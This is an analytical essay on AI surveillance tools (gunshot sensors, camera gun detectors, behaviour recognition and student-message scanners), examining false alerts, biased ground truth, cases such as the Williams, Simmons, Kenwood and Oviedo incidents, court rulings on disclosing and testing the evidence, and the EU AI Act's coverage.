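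In Mannheim, police and the Fraunhofer institute IOSB have tested behaviour recognition on city-centre cameras since 2018. The software reduces people to simplified skeletons and looks for movements such as punches and kicks. Reports from the trial describe it mistaking embraces for fights. This is understandable because people who hug move together quickly and put their arms around each other, and the skeletons don't show facial expressions. An officer who watches the clip can correct the mistake within seconds. The example does not give an error rate, which would require the police to also count embraces that raised no alert and fights the software missed.

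Transport for London tested 11 detectors at Willesden Green Underground station between October 2022 and September 2023. The detectors produced more than 44,000 alerts, 19,000 of which went to station staff in real time, according to documents obtained by the magazine WIRED. These totals don't show how many alerts were correct. The documents describe errors such as fare evasion alerts for children who followed their parents through a ticket gate.

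The trial also shows how an on-screen label can overstate what a detector measures. The developers did not have enough footage of aggressive behaviour to train a detector for it, so the software detected people with raised arms instead. An alert for "aggression" would have meant only that someone had raised their arms, perhaps to wave to a friend. Staff could easily confirm the raised arms in the picture, and might then wrongly feel that they had confirmed the aggression.

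### When police records become the test

Auditors and developers need ground truth, the answers they treat as correct when they score or train a detector. For gunshots, these answers often come from police reports, but an alert can influence the report later used to judge it.

Suppose a detector mistakes a firework for gunfire in a street where someone fired a gun the previous week. The officers who respond expect gunfire, so they search, find an old casing and record a confirmed shooting. The false alert then counts as correct. If the developer trains the next version on that record, the classifier also learns to classify similar fireworks as gunshots.

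Distrust can distort the records in the opposite direction. Lawrence told Michigan Advance that police may trust an alert less if it comes from an area not known for gun violence. If they arrive later and search less carefully, they will find fewer casings, and the records will make alerts from such areas look less reliable than they are. An apparent difference in reliability between two neighbourhoods may then be partly due to how carefully police searched.

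In Chicago, ShotSpotter alerts also influenced street stops that were not responses to a specific alert. The Inspector General found 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not share a record number with any alert. In ten of a sample of 72, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason to stop someone or pat them down for weapons. In one report, officers saw a heavy object in a man's hoodie pocket, cited the "many Shot Spotter alerts" and gang activity nearby, and patted him down. They found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest.

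The Inspector General sampled one report per quarter from each district with sensors, regardless of how many such reports the district had produced, so the sample cannot show how common the practice was. It also leaves out officers who had the alerts in mind but did not write that down. Still, the reports are direct evidence that some officers treated a total of mostly unconfirmed alerts as a fact about the people in an area. Such a total depends on where the city puts its sensors. Only 12 police districts had them, so officers elsewhere would see few alerts or none, however much gunfire there was.

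Stops of this kind can seem to confirm the alerts. Imagine two neighbourhoods, one with sensors and one without, where 2% of people on the street carry an illegal gun. Police make 500 stops in the first and find ten guns, and make 100 stops in the second and find two. They therefore record five times as many gun offences in the neighbourhood with sensors, although people there are no more likely to be armed. A city that used those records to check the alerts would conclude that they came from the right places.

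Data from before the sensors were installed are less prone to this problem. New York's auditors compared the first coverage areas with confirmed shootings from 2014 and found that the two broadly matched, though the city had left out five precincts with high numbers of shootings. This supports the original choice of areas but does not show whether any particular alert was right.

An auditor could reduce the influence of alerts on what officers find by also sending them to search random locations on the same streets, without telling them which locations had an alert. If officers found casings at 4% of the random locations and 12% of the alert locations, about a third of the apparent confirmations could be due to casings that were already there. To estimate how often officers miss casings after a real shot, the auditor could leave marked casings at some locations and count how many the officers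 bring back.

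## Cases in which an alert was trusted too far

Court filings, police reports and press accounts often show how a single alert led to an arrest or a lockdown, because they record who received the alert and what each person did next. An audit can count the alerts after which police found nothing, but it cannot trace these steps. The records also suggest that too much trust in machines is not the full explanation. In two well-known gunshot cases, the software first attributed the sound to a firecracker or a helicopter, and people changed the label. At a school in Maryland, safety staff had cancelled the alert before armed police arrived.

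### A pin on a map in Chicago

On the night of 31 May 2020, Michael Williams gave Safarian Herring a lift on Chicago's South Side. Someone shot Herring during the ride. Williams drove him to a hospital, but he died within days. According to The Independent's *Police jailed a man for murder; algorithm was key evidence* (2021), a corrected version of an Associated Press investigation, Williams told police that a vehicle had pulled up beside him and someone had shot his passenger.

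ShotSpotter's microphones picked up one loud sound at 11:46 p.m. near a junction on Williams's route. The algorithm classified it as a firecracker with 98% confidence, according to the Associated Press passage quoted in The Root's *WTF*. The MacArthur Justice Center's *Amended Civil Rights Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022), filed for Williams in his lawsuit against the city, puts the figure at almost 99%. A reviewer then changed the label to gunshot. Most of the detail about what police did next comes from that complaint, which gives one side's account but quotes police and company documents.

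Four days after the shooting, a detective received the company's report. Its map showed a pin in the northbound lane, inside a circle with a radius of 82 feet (25 metres), the system's margin of error. The detective wrote that the technology had "pinpointed the gunshot's exact location". The margin was about seven times the roughly 3.5 metres between Williams's car and a car in the next lane, so the pin could not show which car the shot came from, or whether it came from a car at all.

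The detectives believed that Williams had fired inside his own car, and they had several ways to check this. The company stated in a disclaimer on the report that the location was approximate and that an enclosed space could affect detection, and it told readers to look for corroboration such as shell casings and witness statements. The medical examiner found no evidence of a close-range shot, and a laboratory found no gunshot residue on the passenger's headrest. Video showed a dark car creeping forward in the next lane and then speeding through a red light. Prosecutors answered that this car's windows appeared to be up. Under police policy, investigators were also supposed to obtain a detailed forensic report for a prosecution, but nobody asked for one until months after the indictment.

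The alert fitted the detectives' theory badly. The company does not guarantee that its sensors will detect shots fired inside cars, so a sound they did detect was, other things being equal, more likely to have come from outside one. Williams's front window was open, which weakens this argument, but the alert was still not evidence of a shot inside the car.

The reviewer may have been right to relabel the sound. Someone shot Herring that night, and Williams's own lawyers place his car near the junction at about the time of the alert. If the sound was the fatal shot, the reviewer corrected the classifier's mistake. The detectives then wrongly treated a sound near a junction as evidence of who had fired. If the sound was a firework, the alert's map pin was unrelated to the killing.

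Police arrested Williams on 28 August 2020, and a grand jury indicted him the following month. In April 2021, his defence asked the court to exclude the ShotSpotter evidence. Prosecutors withdrew it in June and dropped the charges in July for lack of evidence, after he had spent nearly 11 months in jail. In March 2026, the city agreed to pay him $500,000 without any finding that it was responsible, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* (2026).

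SoundThinking (2026) points out that police arrested Williams three months after the alert, following an investigation, and that the arrest report did not mention ShotSpotter. But a prosecutor confirmed in court that the grand jury had heard ShotSpotter evidence, so the alert played a part in the indictment. The company also believes it led to Williams's release by telling prosecutors, on its own initiative, that the acoustic evidence did not support a shot inside the car. The defence had also challenged the evidence, and the prosecutors' public explanation does not make clear which challenge persuaded them.

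The street address given for the sound changed but its location did not, so one widely repeated accusation in the case was wrong. *Shots in the Dark*, a news summary, states that analysts changed the location, which would suggest that they had fitted it to the police's theory. ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client* reports that Vice, which had published the accusation, later added that the original alert and the forensic report identified the same junction. According to the company, the coordinates fell within a large park whose official address was about a mile away.

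### From helicopter to gunfire in Rochester

Prosecutors in Rochester, New York, accused Silvon Simmons of exchanging gunfire with a police officer. Simmons denied firing a shot or owning a gun. ShotSpotter first classified the sounds from that night as a helicopter. Paul Greene, an engineer at the company, testified that an employee reclassified the sounds as gunfire because the Rochester police said to. According to the Innocence Project, an engineer testified at the trial that there were five shots and suggested that two came from Simmons.

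The jury acquitted Simmons of most charges but convicted him of possessing a gun. The Democrat and Chronicle's *Judge tosses conviction of man accused of shooting at cop* (2018) reports that the judge then reversed the conviction. He found that the case had come to depend on ShotSpotter and lacked "buttressing evidence".

The police had good reason to doubt the helicopter label, because by the prosecution's account an officer had fired. But if an employee relabels a sound as gunfire because the police say it was, the new label only repeats their claim and cannot corroborate it. The number of shots counted mattered more than the label. If the count exceeded the number the officer had fired, the extra shots would seem to have come from Simmons, so counting an echo as a shot could have helped convict him.

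ShotSpotter attributes such changes to the difference between the rapid alert and a forensic report for court. According to its reply to Vice (ShotSpotter, 2021), an analyst spends about eight hours on the report, using different tools, and may add rounds or correct the time and place. The company maintains that it never alters these reports or the recordings, and that the reports are "100% exact" on the number, timing and location of shots. IPVM's *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations* reports that the company gave the same explanation for two cases in which an expert changed the number of shots after police asked for a new analysis.

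An analyst who spends longer on a recording can find shots that a reviewer missed in a minute, but can also count shots that were never fired if the analyst knows how many the police expect. The count rises in both cases, so the rise doesn't show which happened. The company could tell the two apart by having analysts count shots in recordings of known gunfire without hearing the police's version of events. Casework can't support a claim of 100% accuracy, because the true number of shots is often in dispute. Longer analysis also doesn't explain the change from helicopter to gunfire, which Greene attributed to the police.

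*Court to ShotSpotter Critics* (Clark and Dooher, 2025), by the company's chief executive and a colleague, treats a later appeal ruling in Simmons's civil suit as a vindication.

### An alert that outweighed the witnesses

Daniel Ortiz, another plaintiff in Williams's lawsuit, was doing his family's laundry in Chicago one afternoon in April 2021 when ShotSpotter reported a single gunshot at the shop next door. His lawyers say that two officers handcuffed him, patted him down and searched the laundromat. Staff in both businesses told the officers they had heard no gunshot. One officer watched the shop's security footage and remarked that nobody in it was acting as if a shot had been fired. After the police had impounded Ortiz's car, the same officer searched it again for a gun, saying that it "definitely has to be in here". The police found no gun but arrested Ortiz on drug charges, which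 the court dismissed the next day.

An officer can learn much more from people within earshot than from a failed search for casings. Suppose the alert had a 70% chance of being right, and there was a 10% chance that none of the staff would notice a real shot. Learning that none of them had noticed one should have lowered the probability to about 19%. The officers instead kept assuming the alert was right and looked for a reason the gun was missing.

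An alert may also affect how officers interpret the next thing they hear. In January 2024, according to the Chicago Tribune (2024), officers were looking for a shooter in the Auburn Gresham neighbourhood after an alert that was probably triggered by fireworks. They heard a loud bang, and one officer fired towards a boy who had just set off a firecracker, but missed. The alert had led the officers to expect gunfire, but the bang might have startled the officer without it, so the case does not prove that the alert caused the shot.

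The same article describes a correct alert that brought no timely help. In May 2023, ShotSpotter detected more than half a dozen gunshots in Avalon Park. Officers were busy and took over half an hour to arrive. They found Areanah Preston, an off-duty colleague, fatally shot on her front lawn.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, was eating crisps with friends after football practice when Omnilert, the district's gun detector, flagged a possible weapon. According to Public Justice (2025), an advocacy group, the district's safety department quickly cancelled the alert and did not call the police, but the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called them. Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* adds that the principal did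 not know the alert had been cancelled.

Allen told The Banner, a local news outlet, that several officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found a crisp packet. Atlanta Black Star reported that, by Allen's account, officers also showed him the flagged picture of him holding the packet.

The human check at Kenwood caught the detector's mistake, but the correction did not reach the principal, who had seen the alert. A clearer box or heat map would have made no difference, because the safety staff already knew the alert was wrong. The principal needed the cancellation to replace the alert on her screen, or a rule that she confirm an alert with the safety department before involving the police. The picture could also have helped at this stage, but only if someone had examined it before officers drew their guns.

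Later explanations differed on what the detector had responded to. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen held it. According to The Banner, the state's inspector general for education concluded that the perceived threat was Allen's hand movement, not the packet. The fix depends on the cause. If the packet's colours raised the score, the company needs more training pictures of shiny objects, whereas a problem with gestures requires more footage of empty hands. A deletion test could compare the explanations by running the same footage through the detector with the packet edited out.

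WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the system had shown no bias, after many people, including Allen's family, claimed it was racially biased. One alert is not enough to establish bias or rule it out, which would require comparing the detector's error rates for Black and white students in similar footage.

The district ordered retraining. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Banner that serious accidents involve "multiple failure points". In January 2026, the neighbouring city of Baltimore held a council hearing on Omnilert and another weapons detector, Evolv (Kansas City Defender, 2026).

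### A clarinet held like a rifle

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes mistakenly flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. According to the police report obtained for News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), the student wore camouflage and a tactical vest and held the instrument "in the position of a shouldered rifle". A human reviewer approved the alert, the company's staff passed it on, and the school went into lockdown.

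The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that an officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers looked at the image again and told him that the supposed rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student hiding in the band room with the others. The boy had dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for the school's dress-up day and said he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet.

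Because dispatchers could recognise the likely mistake from the image, a second careful look might have prevented the lockdown. Local knowledge would also have helped. Camouflage and a vest are evidence of a rifle on an ordinary day, but much weaker evidence on a day when the school has asked pupils to come in costume. A remote reviewer may not know about the costumes and could find out by calling the school office, though the call would delay the response by some seconds if the gun is real.

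ZeroEyes acknowledged that the software had mistaken the clarinet for a weapon, but co-founder Sam Alaimo denied that the company had erred, arguing that it was better to send police than not. He said that schools and police want an alert even if the reviewer has only "a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent also said that the system had worked as intended. This policy is defensible for a possible school shooting, but responding officers need to know that the reviewer may have thought a gun unlikely.

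Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union gave the newspaper a less flattering explanation. He said that when software flags a gun and a reviewer has seconds to decide, the reviewer will lean towards confirming it. The outcome at Oviedo fits both accounts. Comparing reviewers' decisions on the same images with and without the software's alert would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

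### A chat message and an arrest

In August 2023, Gaggle flagged a message by a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee. Friends in a chat had teased her about her complexion and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

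The software correctly found violent words. Her mother blamed it for ignoring the context, but officials could have read the preceding messages before deciding what the words meant. ABC17 News reports that, according to the family's lawsuit, officials treated the message as a "Threat of Mass Violence" and her mother obtained the full chat only later. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had misused the service, which is meant to help adults step in before a problem reaches the police.

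State law may have left little room for such judgment. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. ProPublica reports that the school board argued that it had to suspend the girl and call the police whether or not the threat was serious. If so, an official who read the whole chat and recognised the joke would have taken the same action, and better explanations from Gaggle would not have helped.

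In another Gaggle case, the software deleted the evidence needed to check its alert. In Lawrence, Kansas, it flagged photographs by students in a photography class as possible nudity and removed them from the students' accounts. The principal's office called the students in. Those with copies on their own devices could show that the alert was false, but a student who had no copy would have had to dispute it without the picture.

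### The gun that raised no alert

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a fellow student and then himself. The school's Omnilert software did not detect his gun. Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* reports that the district said he was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun had not been visible.

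WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting* includes a fuller statement Omnilert made after Antonyous Henin, a student wounded in the shooting, sued the company. Omnilert says the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. It says only one of these was in the cafeteria, where the shooting took place, and that it pointed at a different part of the room. The same camera later flagged guns carried by police officers, which is good evidence that the software was running but does not show whether it would have recognised the shooter's gun at a greater distance.

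Which explanation is correct affects what a school should do next. If the gun was in view but too far away, the district needs to test the detector's range. If the camera faced the wrong way, the district needs more cameras or a different layout. Neither step would help detect a gun that stays in a bag until the first shot, as the company believes happened here.

Antioch also shows that an absence of alerts can be weak evidence that no one has a gun. Suppose a visible gun is equally likely to appear on any camera and the software detects 90% of the guns it can see. With software on a quarter of the cameras, it would miss 77.5% of visible guns. If there was a 1% chance that someone was carrying a gun openly, an absence of alerts would lower that chance only to about 0.8%, and it would not change the chance that someone was carrying a concealed gun.

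Henin's lawyer accuses Omnilert of broken promises, and the company denies that its system malfunctioned. The published accounts of the shooting do not describe staff relaxing other precautions because they had the software. The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and installed Evolv's detectors in all its middle and high schools.

### Different failures under one name

| Case | What people acted on | Where the check failed | Did people trust the detector too much? |
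|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Chicago | A pin on a map | Detectives ignored the margin of error and contrary evidence | They trusted its location too much, after a reviewer had overruled its label |
| Simmons, Rochester | A relabelled sound and a count of shots | The label came partly from the police, and the count had no independent support | Not its first answer, which people replaced |
| Ortiz, Chicago | An alert for one gunshot | Officers discounted witnesses and video | Yes, on his lawyers' account |
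| Kenwood | An alert that staff had cancelled | The correction did not reach the principal | The principal did, without knowing of the correction |
| Oviedo | An image of a clarinet | A reviewer confirmed the classifier's error | Possibly, but company policy also favoured sending doubtful alerts |
| Fairview | One sentence from a chat | Officials may have had no discretion over the response | Not clearly, since the words were real |
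| Antioch | No alert | The software had no view of the gun | Only if someone took silence as a sign of safety |

Advice to be more sceptical of AI would have helped most in the Ortiz stop. It is less clear that it would have helped in the Williams case, because a detective who distrusted the machine might have preferred the human reviewer's label and still misread the map. He needed to know what he could prove from a location with a 25-metre margin. At Kenwood and Fairview, it would help to make sure everyone receives a cancellation and to adopt a rule that lets officials consider context.

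Better classifiers would have prevented only some of these incidents. Those at Kenwood and Oviedo would not have happened if the detectors had not mistaken crisps and a clarinet for guns. Greater accuracy would not have helped the girl in Tennessee, whose words the software identified correctly, or changed the outcome at Antioch, where the camera was pointed elsewhere.

### How such cases come to light

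Each of these incidents became public because it ended in an arrest, a lockdown, a lawsuit or a death. Nobody writes a news story when a reviewer dismisses an alert about an umbrella mistaken for a gun, and there is no record when a student brings a gun to school undetected and takes it home again. Ten press reports in a year could mean that ten false alerts led to an armed response, or that a thousand did and reporters heard about 1% of them. The reports alone cannot show how often this happens, or whether gun detectors, gunshot sensors or text scanners cause the most harm per alert.

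These cases can refute a general claim. The Oviedo case shows that human review does not always stop a false alert before it reaches the police, and the Kenwood case shows that a correct review does not always stop the response. Neither case can show that review usually fails.

Vendors' figures do not show how often their alerts are false. ZeroEyes told the Washington Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but calculating a false-alert rate would also require the number of false alerts that its reviewers passed on. Lurye reports that companies closely guard these rates, so the public learns them only where schools keep their own counts.

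Officers in Polk County, Florida, told the school board that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health, or about one for every seven alerts. This measures how often an alert had a serious consequence, but not how many of those children were in danger. A district could find out more by recording, for every alert, what the reviewer saw, who was told of any cancellation, what the police or school did, and what was later found to have happened.

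## What courts and regulators have required to be disclosed

A criminal defendant can demand documents from the prosecution and have a lawyer question its experts under oath. Neither the analyst who receives an alert nor the auditor who reviews thousands of them can do either. Court cases are therefore a good test of whether any outsider can check how the company reached a result.

### A location that moved to the body

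Someone shot Kenneth Lopez in an alley on Dwight Street in Springfield, Massachusetts, in the early hours of 24 March 2015. *Commonwealth v. Rios* (Kafker, 2025), an opinion of the state's highest court, describes how police then looked for a matching ShotSpotter alert. They found one for five shots within about two seconds, but the automatic report placed the shots 200 to 300 yards (roughly 180 to 270 metres) from the body. The report included a comment warning that the location might be wrong.

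Ronald Cayabyab, a company employee, later prepared a forensic report that placed the same five shots at the address where the body lay. He testified that he had recalibrated the data by hand to remove echoes, which often distort locations.

Lawyers for the defendant, Lee Manuel Rios, wanted to know how Cayabyab had done the manual recalibration. The prosecution agreed to hand over the alert records, related data and messages between the company and the police. A judge then ordered it to disclose the positions of the microphones, their maintenance history for 2015 and the service contracts, but refused the rest of the request. The defence said the company would not share the calculations, algorithms and data behind the recalibration. It asked the trial judge to exclude Cayabyab's testimony for that reason, but the judge allowed it.

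Under cross-examination, Cayabyab agreed that he had selected some of the data by hand and reprocessed it "through a process that [he] won't disclose". His report mentioned neither the echoes nor the sounds he had used. The defence also brought out signs that he might have discussed the case with police before settling on the location.

### Why echoes leave room for judgement

The general method of comparing arrival times, called multilateration, is not secret.

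Suppose two microphones stand 1,000 metres apart and someone fires a gun on the straight line between them. Sound travels about 340 metres per second. If the first microphone records the shot one second earlier than the other, the gun was about 340 metres closer to the first, so it was about 330 metres from the first and 670 from the other. If the gun could have been off that line, the time difference only places it somewhere on a curve, so the calculation needs a third microphone.

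Now suppose a building blocks the direct sound to the first microphone, which records only an echo that has travelled 200 metres further. The echo arrives about 0.59 seconds late, so the difference in arrival times between the microphones shrinks to 0.41 seconds, or 140 metres. The calculation puts the gun 430 metres from the first microphone, an error of 100 metres. Errors can be larger when two curves cross at a shallow angle.

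Someone has to decide which recorded sounds to use. If four microphones each record the direct sound and one echo of a single shot, there are 16 ways to choose one sound from each. The direct sound always arrives before its echo, so the earliest sound is usually the best choice. But the direct sound may be too faint to register. And when someone fires five shots in two seconds, an echo of the first shot can arrive among the sounds of the later shots.

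With only three microphones, choosing the wrong sound can still produce a crossing point that looks as good as the right one. With a fourth, the curves seldom all meet at one point if one of the times comes from an echo. An analyst can then drop a microphone that doesn't fit. This may be correct, but an analyst who knows where the body was found may unintentionally favour the sounds that lead there.

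Another expert could check the analyst's choice of sounds if given a list of those kept and dropped, their arrival times and how well each fitted the final location. The company could provide this for one case without revealing how its classifier recognises gunfire. With the microphone positions and complete recordings, an expert could also calculate a location independently, which would test Cayabyab's answer but not explain how he reached it.

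### What the Massachusetts court decided

A jury convicted Rios of murder in 2018. He later argued that his lawyer should have hired an audio expert. He submitted a statement by Robert Maher, the gunshot acoustics specialist who examined ShotSpotter's reviewer instructions for the Associated Press. Maher wrote that the forensic report did not contain enough information to assess the accuracy of the company's calculations.

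The court found that his testimony would have added little, because the defence lawyer had already complained about the missing information and questioned Cayabyab well. This reasoning puts a defendant in a difficult position, because an expert who doesn't have the calculation can't find a mistake in it and can only repeat the lawyer's complaint that it is missing.

Rios also relied on testimony that Paul Greene, another company employee, had given in a California case. Greene had said that analysts' adjustments are manual and therefore subjective, and that nobody outside the company had validated this later processing. The court again found that the jury had heard much the same from Cayabyab.

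The murder conviction stood on other evidence. Rios had admitted the killing to several people, once on a recording, and had sold the murder weapon. Police found a bullet a few feet from the body, and a letter by Rios placed him and Lopez on Dwight Street just before the shooting. Cayabyab's location was therefore probably right and the automatic one wrong. But one successful correction does not show how often manual reprocessing improves a location, and future cases may not have as much other evidence.

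The court wrote in a footnote that judges should allow a hearing on the reliability of this forensic use of ShotSpotter if a defendant asks for one. Rios had not asked, and the court knew of no Massachusetts court that had held such a hearing.

### Trade secrecy

In its 2022 annual report, quoted in *When Technology Testifies* (Mazzone, 2025), SoundThinking states that it relies partly on trade secrets to stay competitive. A company witness in Florida said microphone locations are kept from the public because some microphones are on private homes and people might damage them.

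Neither reason requires keeping the information from a defence expert. A judge can order disclosure on condition that the expert keeps the information confidential, and the Springfield judge ordered the prosecution to hand over microphone locations. Commercial secrecy is also a weaker argument for withholding an analyst's choices in one case than for withholding the software, because a competitor would learn little from those choices.

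### Letting a jury hear the evidence

A judge who admits a recording or report lets the jury consider it but has not necessarily found it correct. How much support the evidence needs depends on what the prosecution wants to prove with it.

In *People v. Hardy* (2021), as Mazzone describes it, California prosecutors had to prove that the defendant had fired a semi-automatic weapon. Police officers had heard six, possibly seven, shots but could not identify the gun. The prosecution relied on a ShotSpotter recording with seven distinct sounds. Many revolvers hold six rounds, so a seventh shot would suggest another type of gun, but the seventh sound could also have been an echo.

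The appeal court reversed the conviction. The recording was the only unambiguous evidence of the type of weapon, and the trial judge had admitted it without the kind of expert testimony on margins of error and training that other courts had heard. In *State v. Thornton* (2020), a Louisiana appeal court accepted a non-expert investigator's explanation of ShotSpotter because the prosecution had used the evidence only to support other proof.

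In *Commonwealth v. Weeden* (2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered a defendant's right to question the person behind a report. Prosecutors accused Angelo Weeden of firing at a car, which had two bullet holes. He said he had been at his girlfriend's house, and police found no shell casings or bullets where the shots were supposedly fired. The prosecution used a ShotSpotter summary to show when and where someone had fired. A detective testified about the system instead of the person who had reviewed the report.

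The US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront witnesses against them, but that right covers only statements that courts classify as "testimonial", such as those made mainly to prove a past event for a later prosecution. The majority held that the ShotSpotter summary was nontestimonial, like an emergency call, because its main purpose was to help police respond to a shooting. The prosecution could therefore use it without calling the reviewer to testify.

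Wecht (2023), in *Commonwealth v. Weeden*, agreed that precedent required this result but objected to its effect. He pointed out that a human reviewer decides which sounds count as gunshots and can change the number of shots. The summary carried a warning that it was only "for initial investigative purposes", because a forensic engineer might later change the timing, location and count. Yet the jury could treat it as proof, and Weeden could not ask the reviewer how sure they had been or what they had changed. A hurried judgement can therefore escape the questioning that a slower forensic report would face, because the faster a reviewer has to work, the easier it is to describe the result as a response to an emergency.

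### The company's reading of the Simmons ruling

Silvon Simmons, the Rochester man whose gun conviction a judge had overturned, sued the police and lost in 2024. Before the trial, the judge in the civil case barred ShotSpotter employees from giving an opinion on whether the recorded noises were gunshots. On the recording, the jurors heard one noise and, about two seconds later, four more in quick succession. The officer had fired four times, so if the first noise was a gunshot, it would support his account that Simmons fired first.

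In *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025), a non-precedential order, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the decision to admit the recordings. The court found them relevant because a reasonable juror could hear five gunshots, and authentic because Greene had explained how the system stored them and how he knew nobody had altered them. It left questions about the system's accuracy, including its first classification of the noises as a helicopter, to the jury.

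The court rejected Simmons's attempt to exclude the recordings and found them relevant and authentic. Clark and Dooher, writing for the company, call the ruling "fresh judicial affirmation" that its technology meets the highest standards of accuracy, transparency and due process. But an unaltered recording is authentic even if the sound was a firework, and the appeal judges did not decide how often the system classifies sounds correctly. They distinguished the case from Simmons's criminal trial partly because the company's employee had not been allowed to give an expert opinion in this case.

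According to the appeal judges, the judge in the criminal case overturned the conviction partly because Simmons had not received subpoenaed records that he needed to question the company's witness effectively.

Admitting the recording without the company's opinion is a reasonable compromise, because it keeps evidence that may help the jury and leaves out a conclusion the defence cannot check. But jurors then have to recognise gunshots by ear with no training.

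### When a court finds the method reliable

Levine (2023), in *J.A.R., a Child v. State of Florida*, upheld a finding that ShotSpotter evidence was reliable. Police in Riviera Beach had responded to a ShotSpotter alert for one gunshot and found a gun on a teenager walking away from the area. His lawyer challenged ShotSpotter's expert under the *Daubert* standard, which many American courts use for scientific testimony. Under that standard, judges may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and its error rate.

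The expert explained that armies had used multilateration to locate artillery in the First World War and that aviation still uses it. He also cited an independent audit, paid for by the company, that reported 97% accuracy and a 0.41% error rate. The trial judge found this sufficient. The appeal court agreed and added that an expert can testify about a tool's results without knowing all of its algorithms.

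The history of multilateration is evidence that the method can locate a sound, but not that a gun made the sound. The fourth microphone in Riviera Beach, which the court thought confirmed the findings of the other three, also supports only the location.

The court did not fully explain the two audit figures. An accuracy of 97% implies a 3% error rate, so the 0.41% figure cannot include every kind of error. It may count false alerts but not missed shootings. If the audit used the company's usual method, both figures also depend on which errors customers reported.

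The court also cited decisions in Nebraska and California that had accepted the technology, and noted that the expert had testified more than 70 times. This record shows that judges are willing to hear the evidence, but it is not a further test of the system. If later courts rely on earlier rulings, many decisions can rest on the same weak test.

Max, the head of a public defender's forensic division, argues that courts should exclude ShotSpotter evidence until someone has validated the method. He calls for testing its performance, checking that the software does what its designers intended, and measuring error rates, including those of the human reviewers. To show the risk, he cites a coding error in DNA software in Queensland, Australia, that led to incorrect interpretations in at least 60 cases.

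Some of Max's evidence is weaker than he suggests, because he treats Chicago's unconfirmed alerts as a sign of error. But his argument for testing does not depend on those alerts, or on anyone understanding how the classifier works. Even if the company released all its code, people might not be able to work out why a neural network classified a particular sound as a gunshot, but they could still measure how often it was wrong by testing it on sounds whose source is known.

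### Grounds for a stop

Police need less evidence to stop someone than to convict them. In the United States, an officer may briefly detain a person on "reasonable suspicion", meaning specific facts that suggest the person is involved in a crime. Courts have held that the probability of involvement can be considerably less than 51%. A court can therefore uphold a stop after an alert that was more likely false than true.

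In May 2026, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered a police stop made after gunshot alerts. At about 2 a.m. one night in 2019, a Pittsburgh officer received two alerts for a total of five shots. He arrived 10 to 15 seconds after the second alert and saw Jamar Foster and a woman in a parked car. Foster got out and walked towards a house, and the officer ordered him back. Police later charged Foster with drink-driving, and he argued that the stop was unlawful.

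Dougherty (2026), writing for the majority in *Commonwealth v. Foster*, found the stop lawful because of all the circumstances taken together: the alerts, the hour, the officer's quick arrival, the absence of other people, Foster's walking away and the woman's movements in the car. Hall (2026), in *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system*, reports that the vote was 5 to 2.

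The majority did not rule on ShotSpotter's accuracy, because Foster's lawyers had not contested that the alerts showed gunfire. The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) raised the question of how often the system sends an alert when nobody has fired, but it could not add evidence missing from the original hearing. The alerts in this case were apparently right, since police found shell casings beside the car and the woman said she had fired her gun by accident.

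Donohue (2026) dissented in *Commonwealth v. Foster*. She also assumed that the alerts were right, but she found nothing suspicious in the couple's behaviour before the order to stop. That left only the fact that Foster was near the reported shots, which she considered insufficient. ShotSpotter takes 30 to 45 seconds to send an alert, so the officer arrived at least 40 to 60 seconds after the shots. In that time, someone could run 200 to 300 metres at five metres a second, and a car could have arrived. The officer also testified that the location was accurate only to within 80 to 100 feet, and he could not rule out that someone had fired on the next block.

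Donohue's objection applies even to a perfect classifier, because a correct alert establishes that someone fired a gun nearby but not who did. Dougherty's description of the system includes the people who review the sounds, although the prosecution had argued that an alert is more trustworthy than an anonymous tip because the technology has no human element.

Massachusetts courts have disagreed about the same issue. In *Commonwealth v. Ford*, a judge who heard evidence on a stop found that the alert system "lacks reliability", but the state's Appeals Court later viewed the stop differently. *Commonwealth v. Juan A. Arias*, a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case, concerns the narrower question of whether police may stop a lone person hurrying away from the location of a single alert.

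### What the EU's AI Act covers

American courts decide on disclosure case by case, usually after an arrest. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires disclosure before anyone uses a system, but its strictest duties apply only to uses it classifies as high-risk.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch police or other emergency services or set their priorities, as well as police tools for assessing the reliability of evidence and for profiling people during criminal investigations. The list does not name gun detectors, fight detectors or gunshot sensors, but the dispatch category could cover a gunshot sensor that sends officers to an address. A camera system that alerts only a school's own staff to a gun does not clearly fit any of these categories. For schools, the list covers software that watches for cheating in exams, but not software that scans pupils' messages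 for threats. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so a programme like SKYNET would fall outside it.

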